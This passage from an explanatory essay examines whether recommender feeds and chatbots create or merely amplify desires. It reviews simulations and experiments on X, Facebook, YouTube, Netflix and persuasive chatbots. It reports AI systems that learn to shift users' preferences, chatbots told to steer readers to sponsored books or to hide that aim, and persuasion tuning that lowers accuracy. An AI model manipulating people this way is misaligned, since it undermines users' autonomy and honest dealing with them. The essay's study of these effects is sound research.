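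Some made-up numbers show how this works. Say a trusting reader gives 5 points for ordinary news and 8 for clickbait, and a disillusioned reader gives 1 point at most. A system with a horizon of one step picks clickbait, because 8 beats 5. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, while sticking to news earns 15. Looking further ahead exposes the cost of losing the reader's trust. (If everything really ended after step three, the best plan would be news twice and then clickbait, for 18 points. A system that always plans three steps ahead from wherever it is never reaches that last step.)

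Lengthening a system's horizon gives it time to influence people more slowly and to make up for any score it loses at first, but it also makes delayed harms count in the score. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to build addictive habits, which takes longer than one click. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether recommenders in actual use learn such strategies.

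It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender that picks each video to maximize predicted viewing time for the whole session seems to make one choice at a time, but its predictions include everything the user will watch afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining such a system on the data it generates, it moves towards the same policy as a system that plans the whole session, provided its predictions are accurate and users' behaviour is stable enough to learn. A company could therefore sincerely but mistakenly describe it as short-sighted.

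### Estimating what users would have wanted

The 2024 model takes the person's reward functions and the transition rule as known. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked on estimating, before a company releases a recommender, how it would change users.

They describe a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a matching list x. The user's engagement with the item is u·x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For comparison, they wanted to know how preferences would develop in a user who could see and take in all the available content. No such user exists, so they substituted a user with a random feed and called the resulting changes in preferences *natural preference shifts*.

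Let uₜ be the user's preferences at step t under the recommender, nₜ the preferences the same user would have had with the random feed, and xₜ the item the user picks under the recommender. The distance between the two developments is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ]

where Σₜ adds up the steps and E averages over chance.

A girl might pick a guitar video (1, 0) first and a diet video (0, 1) second.

- At step 1 her preferences for guitar and dieting are (3, 3) under the recommender and would have been (3, 2) with the random feed. The guitar video is worth 3 either way, so the difference is 0.
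- At step 2 they are (3, 6) and would have been (3, 2). The diet video is worth 6 to her now and would have been worth 2, so the difference is 4.

The total distance is D = 0 + 4 = 4.

If she had picked the guitar video both times, D would have been 0, even though her interest in dieting had grown just as much. D can also be negative, when the recommender has weakened her taste for the things she picks, and a negative step can cancel a positive one. An engineer might use D as an alarm, but a D of 0 doesn't prove her preferences are unchanged. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could easily replace it.

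They tested the idea entirely on simulated users. These users followed a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences they expect the available content to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave a recommender an incentive to push users towards those preferences.

One recommender was short-sighted, one used reinforcement learning to plan ahead, and one planned ahead but with a penalty for shifting preferences. Each received three scores for how well the items it led users to pick suited the users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the random feed.

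| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalized reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than the penalized one. If we score them only by users' current preferences, which is roughly what an engagement score measures, the order reverses. The recommender that changed its users most then looks best, because by the end they like what it gives them.

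The researchers trained the penalized system on the same three scores they then used to judge it, which makes its high total less impressive. It also had about 30% less engagement than the unpenalized one, a loss many companies would not accept. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users, which need not happen in every setting. The simulation therefore shows that the effect is possible and that engineers could detect it, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in any real feed.

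In that comparison, the researchers could read preferences directly from the simulated users, which no company can do with real users. When they estimated preferences from users' choices instead, the penalized system still scored higher. But the estimates overstated the unpenalized system's score, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33.

### Compared with what?

Both papers measure influence against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the verdict. Suppose that after a year with a feed, a girl's interest in dieting is 8 and her interest in the guitar is 5, and that her interest in the guitar would have been 5 in any case. The figures in this table are invented.

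| Baseline | Interest in dieting under the baseline | Increase due to the feed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 2 | 6 | The feed put dieting above the guitar |
| Random feed | 3 | 5 | The feed put dieting above the guitar |
| Chronological feed | 6 | 2 | Dieting already came first, and the feed strengthened it |
| Rival's feed | 8 | 0 | The feed had no influence |

Her parents could say that the feed created her preference for dieting over the guitar, and the company could say that it only amplified a preference she already had. Both would be right, because they would be measuring the change from different baselines.

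Better data would not settle this. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) makes a similar point about measuring how much each training example affects an AI model. The ranking of the examples can depend on which comparison the researcher chooses, even when every effect is computed exactly, because each comparison measures a different effect.

None of the baselines is neutral, either. Without the app, a girl would still have television, friends and other apps, so "no app" means comparing the app with those influences. A random feed depends on what people upload, so if much of that is about dieting, much of the feed will be too. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts she follows, is perhaps the most common choice in research, according to Carroll and colleagues. But she may follow some of those accounts because the app recommended them last year, so the baseline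 may already include part of the influence it is supposed to measure. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues counted serving ordinary news as doing nothing and admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary.

The baseline should depend on the decision being made. Parents deciding whether their daughter should have the app need to compare using it with not having it. A regulator considering a rule that feeds must be chronological needs to compare the existing feed with a chronological one, and an engineer choosing between two versions of a recommender should compare them with each other.

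*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also lets the baseline depend on context, and suggests that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. It proposes limiting both how far a system may move someone's preferences from the baseline in total and how far it may move them in a single step. Its formula compares average preferences, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If a feed is equally likely to raise or lower a user's interest in dieting by 5, the average stays the same, although the user is certain to change. The 2024 definition would detect this change because it compares the probabilities of whole paths.

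Kanwal and Tran also point out that leaving people alone is a poor standard when they are already on a harmful course, such as addiction. If a girl would have become ill without the app, a feed that helped her recover would count as influencing her, while one that left her to get worse would not.

### When a rival would have done the same

The last row of the table is an example of *overdetermination*, in which each of two causes would have been enough to produce the effect. So is the case of the boy with two betting apps, where the removal test failed. Suppose his craving would be 2 with no betting app and 8 with either app or both. Removing both apps would lower his craving by 6 points, but removing only one would not lower it at all.

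*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether a piece of information influenced a language model's answer by removing it and asking again. The paper accepts the same consequence, that information counts as having had no influence if it only supported an answer the model would have given anyway.

That may be a reasonable rule for deciding what an answer depended on, but it is a poor test of whether an app produced a craving, because every company in an industry could clear itself by pointing to the others. Making an app inactive doesn't solve the problem if the boy opens a rival app instead, because the rival's effect then counts as part of the "natural" evolution of his preferences.

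The 2024 definition can be partly defended because it compares the whole path of a person's states of mind, not only its end. If the rival app would have produced the same craving a month later, the paths differ, so the first app counts as an influence. The definition misses only cases in which the rival would have had the same effect at the same time. But someone who cares only about the final craving may think a month's difference is trivial.

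A better approach is to remove the apps together as well as separately, and then look at what each one did. Records of what the boy saw and how he responded can show which app he was using when the craving grew, even if another would have replaced it. But only a comparison with that app's absence can show whether his life would have gone better without it.

### Influence, incentive and intention

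A system influences people's preferences when its actions change them. It has an incentive to do so when the policies that would score best change preferences. Intention here means choosing an action because of the change it will bring about. Any of these can occur without the others.

A random playlist can influence someone's preferences, for example by leaving them with a love of bagpipes, without having an objective. An objective may also reward changing users when the system is not capable enough to work out how. By definition, there is an incentive to influence a person only if *every* best policy does so. If two policies tie for best and only one of them changes users, there is no incentive, but the company may still release the one that changes them.

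A system can have an incentive to influence preferences even without anything resembling intention. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people's preferences, every optimal policy changes them, so the objective counts as creating an influence incentive. Earlier researchers would have called this an accidental side effect, because the system gains nothing from the change itself. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can also be harmful.

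Some of these distinctions come from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They noted that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the system would learn it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does it.

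They tested this with a simple task in which a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero. If the program didn't influence the numbers, its best guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable, and so easier to predict later. Programs trained with an ordinary learning method did not learn to do this. When the researchers trained many copies side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the programs often did learn it, although the measure of error was the same as before. In a simulated news feed, the same training method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. An engineer who changed the training method but not the objective could therefore unintentionally turn a harmless recommender into one that changes its users.

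Krueger and colleagues also warned that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is not the same as forbidding it to change them, and the system may still do so by accident. They often preferred removing the incentive over giving the system an incentive to keep preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Later simulations modeled users' political views. Evans and Kasirzadeh showed in 2021 that a simple reinforcement-learning recommender learned to tamper with users' preferences if seeing opposing views made those users more polarized, although nobody had designed it to polarize them (recounted in Sparr 2022, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*). Sparr then deliberately designed rewards that encouraged recommenders to manipulate simulated users' political beliefs, so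 in that case the designer clearly intended the manipulation. If both kinds of recommender changed users' views by the same amount and in the same direction, measuring the change would not tell us which kind the users had been using.

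## What experiments on recommender feeds show

The simulated users in the last section changed because researchers had given them a rule for changing. Real people may not follow any such rule, so we need experiments on them. Most large experiments on feeds have dealt with politics, after years of worry that recommenders were radicalizing voters, and they measure opinions more often than desires. They still bear on the amplification claim, because a company can say that its feed only strengthened a political opinion the user already had, just as it says about a wish to be thin.

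### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a feed can move opinions comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which selected and ordered posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run the experiment without X's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

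Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Randomly assigning them to a feed therefore tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
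| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. It also made them 5.2 points less likely to have cut back their use of X. Switching the algorithm off made no measurable difference to any of these. About 3,760 people took part in the switching-off experiment, compared with about 1,200 in the other, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a measurable effect.

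Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed users 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched it on started following conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching back doesn't undo the change.

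The researchers checked this in a smaller group by recording what each person's chronological feed contained, whether or not the person was using it. Those feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts among people who had switched the algorithm on than among people who had stayed chronological. So on X, at least, the chronological baseline contains some of the influence it is used to measure.

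Differences between the two groups of users might also explain the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and people who like to control their feed may also react differently to what it shows them. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits and got similar results, but they accept that unrecorded traits may play a part.

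Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Several details favour amplification. The survey listed complaints about the Trump investigations, such as that they were an attack on people like the respondent. The algorithm had a larger effect on agreement with the complaints that fewer people in the control group accepted, and Gauthier and colleagues infer that it mainly affected more loyal Trump supporters. Republicans and independents also seem to account for most of the other changes, while Democrats changed little, though the sample was too small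 to test this reliably. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the feed appeared to work by increasing engagement and amplifying content, not by direct ideological persuasion.

A company could fairly cite all of this. But about one more person in 18 called the investigations unacceptable than would have on the chronological feed. For those additional people the opinion was new, even if they already sympathized with Trump. Whether we call this amplification depends on how broadly we describe the attitudes they already had.

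The result on policy priorities comes closest to measuring a preference in the strict sense, because participants ranked policy areas. Most Americans presumably care to some degree about both crime and health care, so a feed can change which of them comes first without giving anyone a new concern, which would be selective amplification. Of the four kinds of effect a system can have on a desire, the X experiment provides evidence of strengthening, and also of directing, since people with some interest in politics came to follow particular activists. It contains no clear case of origination. It also can't show whether an algorithm with another objective would have moved people to the left, because it compared a single algorithm with no algorithm. Quattrociocchi thinks engagement ranking could plausibly favour other political views in other countries.

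### Evidence that feeds follow demand

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on Meta's platforms that had a different result. During the 2020 US election, the researchers moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. Yet their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months. The trial was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.

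According to Fortune (2023), David Lazer, a Northeastern University professor who worked on the research, thinks feed algorithms help users act on inclinations they already have. On this reading, the algorithm does little more than activate existing desires. It keeps people scrolling longer, and the extra scrolling stops when the algorithm is removed.

The X experiment weakens that reading. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions when they switched the algorithm on, but none when they switched it off. Guess and colleagues tested only switching it off. Their participants had all been using algorithmic feeds, so both those who kept the algorithm and those who lost it had already had the chance to follow whatever it showed them. The trial therefore can't show what users would have thought if they had never had the algorithm.

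The Meta result is still good evidence that making feeds chronological would have done little to reduce American polarization within three months, which a regulator might want to know. An experiment that switched Facebook's algorithm on might also have found no effect, because Facebook's algorithm showed people less political content than the chronological feed did, whereas X's showed them more. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that users who lost the algorithm spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, so some of them may have exchanged one company's recommender for another's.

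Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, examined what YouTube's recommender does when no human is choosing. They had bots replay the viewing histories of real Americans. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the other three followed the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top suggestion. The researchers used 125 histories and deliberately included many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, although histories dominated by far-right news made up only about 1% of their data.

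The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to the videos in a centrist person's history. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 more videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

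This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes its viewers towards extremes, at least on desktop computers and since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence about where the viewers' tastes came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues calculate a user's "preference" by subtraction:

preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

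The real users had been seeing YouTube's recommendations all along. If those recommendations had shaped their tastes in earlier years, this formula would count the result as the users' own preference. The researchers also found that people who watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more of them, although YouTube did not start recommending more. They conclude that such a run signals a change in the viewer's preferences, but the finding does not show what caused the change.

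A bot has no desires for a feed to strengthen, so the experiment can't directly support any of the four kinds of effect. But it does make it less likely that the recommender strengthens people's desires by serving ever more extreme videos.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested people instead of bots. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total. In three of the experiments, each person watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side of the issue. A slanted recommender offered three videos that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and participants answered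 questions roughly a week before the session and again right after it.

The slanted recommender changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowering the share that conservatives chose by 12. Opinions hardly changed. Most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero, and one of the few exceptions was a shift of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos, and a series that grew more extreme had no more effect than one that didn't.

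The difference between choices and opinions matters because companies infer what users want from what they choose. Someone picking videos at random would also have watched about 12 points more from the side the recommender favored, because more of those videos were on offer. A company that logged the conservatives' choices might have concluded that they had developed a stronger taste for conservative videos, when only the selection of videos had changed.

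These experiments support little beyond activation within a single session. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups, and that people may be easier to influence on less prominent issues. A 13-year-old's idea of how thin she should be is probably less settled than a voter's view of gun control.

### When people watch what they would rather not

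Even if feeds mostly follow demand, people may not want to see more of the content they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

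Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those tweets were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about the other party. In Twitter's own tests, people had nevertheless spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking. A feed can therefore hold people's attention for longer while showing them political posts they say they don't want.

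People's stated preferences aren't a perfect guide either. When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets by users' own ratings, anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because the new feed had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same.

The results from Milli and colleagues are consistent with activation, here the anger a tweet provokes in its reader. But they recorded each feed at only one moment, so their results can't show whether the anger lasts.

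*Digital Addiction* (2021), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, measured lasting changes in demand. The researchers tracked how much about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. This group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less made people use them less later, which implies that using them more has the opposite effect. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that using the apps strengthens demand for them.

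The researchers also gave some participants a tool for limiting their own time on each app. They weren't paid to use it, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. On average, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, and participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or 48 minutes a day beyond what they would have chosen in advance.

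This comes close to an endorsement test on real products, and nearly a third of the use fails it. That figure is an average, and participants differ widely. *Digital addiction* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Allcott and colleagues did not change anyone's feed, so we can't tell how much of the habit came from recommenders and how much from other things, such as friends' messages. They ran the experiment in 2020, before short-video feeds had spread across most platforms, and their 31% estimate depends on their model's assumptions. In the model, a person's enjoyment also depends on their accumulated past use, much as Stigler and Becker's listener builds up skill in music. An economist could therefore still say that the underlying taste never changed,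 and Allcott and colleagues note that a habit may reflect learning that benefits the user. But the time limits make it hard to believe that such learning explains all 48 minutes.

### Looking for new tastes

To show that a feed had created a taste, researchers would need a different kind of experiment, in which they showed people more of something for a while, stopped, and then checked whether people still sought it out. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment that resembles the first half of this. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million users each saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from outside it. The aim was to measure how recommendations shift viewing from some titles to others while the extra recommendations last. If some viewers kept looking for unscripted shows months after their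 recommendations had returned to normal, that would be much better evidence of a new taste.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) mentions other work from the same year, in which repeated recommendations of places changed where individuals went and, in the long run, concentrated people in the same locations. This finding is more interesting than a change in clicks because it concerns behaviour outside the app, but it most naturally supports directing an existing desire. Someone who wanted to eat out anyway goes to the restaurant the app suggests, and may go back to the old one if the suggestions stop.

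### Years, childhood and whole populations

None of these trials followed people for much more than three months, while many people have used feeds for a decade or more. If a feed raised a girl's interest in dieting by 1% a week, that interest would rise from 2 to 2.14 in seven weeks, which few surveys would detect. After 41 weeks, it would pass 3, the level of her other interests. Small effects may not compound like this, though. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that nobody knows whether the effect found on X grows or fades in the long term.

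The trials also provide little evidence about children. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, and those in the experiment on digital addiction were 34. Allcott and colleagues found similar main effects when they looked only at participants under 30, but that group was still 24 on average. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the amplification claim, since children have fewer settled preferences for a feed to amplify. If feeds ever create desires on a large scale, they are likely to do so in childhood, but researchers can hardly test this by assigning ten-year-olds to a feed for five years.

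Changes that reach everyone at once are even harder to detect, because a trial compares people whose exposure differs. As an invented example, suppose feeds have raised pupils' average desire to diet at one school from 2 to 5, partly because pupils talk to each other about the videos. Researchers then pay a few pupils to give up the app for a month. These pupils' desire to diet falls only to 4.8, because their friends still talk about dieting. The researchers measure an effect of 0.2, although feeds have raised the desire by 3.

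Several of these researchers acknowledge a version of this problem. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm changes what people post, and those posts also appear in chronological feeds. Liu and colleagues kept the supply of videos largely fixed, and the model of digital addiction leaves out the possibility that one person's use increases other people's.

A trial that measures individuals can even get the direction of an overall change wrong. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier research, that recommenders can broaden what each individual explores while concentrating demand overall. Suppose ten people each listen to three bands, with no overlap, so that 30 bands have an audience. A recommender then gets all ten to listen to the same six of those bands. A trial on individuals would show that each person's range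 had doubled, but 24 bands would have lost their audience.

None of this is evidence that large hidden effects exist, and critics of feeds can't blame every null result on the method. Researchers could learn more by assigning whole schools or towns to different feeds, because the results would then include the influence of classmates and neighbours. Even then, most of the videos would come from creators elsewhere who had already adapted their work to the existing feeds.

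## What experiments on persuasive chatbots show

Researchers who study a real feed usually have to accept the objective its company chose, as in the X experiment. Chatbots are easier to experiment on because researchers can write an aim into a chatbot's instructions, give different people chatbots with different aims, and check whether people's desires change to match. Most of these experiments have studied political opinion, but a few have studied shopping and companionship, which are closer to the desires that the amplification claim is about.

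### Steering readers to sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to count as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In two groups the system only listed the sponsored books first, while in the other three the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them.

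Each participant could then keep the book or take $1. Afterwards the researchers explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books, and let everyone choose again.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
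| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People picked sponsored books about as often in a conversation with a chatbot as on a search page, but more than twice as often when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered that rate by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that may be due to chance. A chatbot that hid its aim persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias.

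The objective test gives a clear result here, because if the random draw had selected other books for sponsorship, the chatbot would have promoted those and many readers would have chosen them. But the test gives the same result for a waiter who sells fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday. These readers already wanted something to read, and the chatbot directed them to a particular title.

Salvi and colleagues think the chatbot also made people want the book it recommended. They argue that people who had merely given in would have taken $1 instead of the book, but those a chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. Another explanation is that few people cared much which book they got. In every group, most people preferred $1 to their book, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People mildly interested in several books would behave this way whichever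 one the chatbot recommended.

The second decision tests whether people endorsed their choice once they knew how it had come about. About 460 people in the three persuasion groups first kept their book, and 73 of them, about one in six, took the dollar after the explanation. In the search-page group, 10 of about 133 did. Most people stood by their choice, but the test was easy to pass. Many of the 460 had picked an unsponsored book and had little to object to, and someone who resents a sales pitch may still not want to swap a $7 book for a dollar.

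Salvi and colleagues also looked at how the chatbots persuaded people. The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but praise did not predict which conversations would succeed. The best predictor was how much the chatbot hedged about the other books, adding caveats and warnings, followed by how flatly it described them. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the success. If they did, "amplification" describes only part of what happened, because a system can also change what someone ranks first by weakening their interest in the alternatives.

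### Learning to want a chatbot's company

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, about a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have done so. A survey like this can't show whether using AI made people want its company or whether people who wanted company used AI more. A defender of the amplification claim will assume that the desire for company came first.

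Randomly assigning who talks to a chatbot, and about what, removes this ambiguity. Lonely people should then be spread evenly across the groups, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the conversations. The other groups provide the baseline that the removal test needs. Random assignment also includes people who would never have sought out a chatbot for this purpose, and a new preference would be easiest to see in them.

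Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned some to talk about personal matters, some about non-personal ones and some about anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human.

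In the personal group, the share who would choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. In the non-personal group, the share who would choose AI fell from 20.2% to 19.0%, and the share who would choose a human barely changed. Personal conversations raised the preference for AI by about 13 points relative to the non-personal group, although nobody had told ChatGPT to produce this effect.

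This is better evidence of a new preference than any of the feed experiments provide, because some people who would not have taken a personal problem to AI now would. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. The two groups also began 11 points apart, more than random assignment would normally produce, perhaps because different people dropped out of each. The analysis adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, but it included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers asked people whom they would talk to, but did not observe whom they then talked to.

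Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, and the researchers then assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Most of this gap came from people who had wanted an AI, got a human, and changed their minds. The share preferring AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5% among participants who talked to a human, and rose by only about 2 points, from 67.7%, among those who talked to an AI. People who talked to a stranger also found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected.

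So beliefs were part of what changed. Someone who learns that a stranger is kind, or that a chatbot listens well, may choose differently next time without any new desire. New beliefs may also explain some of the change in the 28-day trial.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring desire itself by separating how much people *liked* a chatbot from how much they *wanted* more of it. They altered the chatbot's behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity. The settings ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and eager for a relationship). Each of the 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot at one setting for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

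At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People's sadness at the end of conversations increased over time, and it increased faster with the warm versions. People felt less understood as the weeks went by, but the warm versions left them more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for their mental or social health.

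People wanted more of the product while enjoying it less, which is hard to explain as their learning that it is good. Besides meeting the demand that Mark Zuckerberg said people already have, the AI companions raised it, much as John Kenneth Galbraith feared production would. How attached people became depended on a setting the researchers controlled, so the objective test also points to the system. The effects were modest, however. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and much of its increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The warmest setting was also less appealing than a moderate one, so a company could not get more attachment simply by increasing the warmth.

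### Changing political opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

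A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people about 6 points towards its position, compared with people who got no persuasion, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them about 9. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods could move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had started out disagreeing.

Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained a model after its initial training could matter more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points Hackenburg and colleagues predicted a model would gain from 100 times as much computing power in its initial training.

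The researchers also optimized a chatbot's replies for persuasion by training a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. For the open models they tested, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for false ones.

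The amount of information mattered most for persuasion. Of eight strategies, telling the chatbot to give facts and evidence worked best, beating storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. The number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across conditions. But chatbots that made more claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

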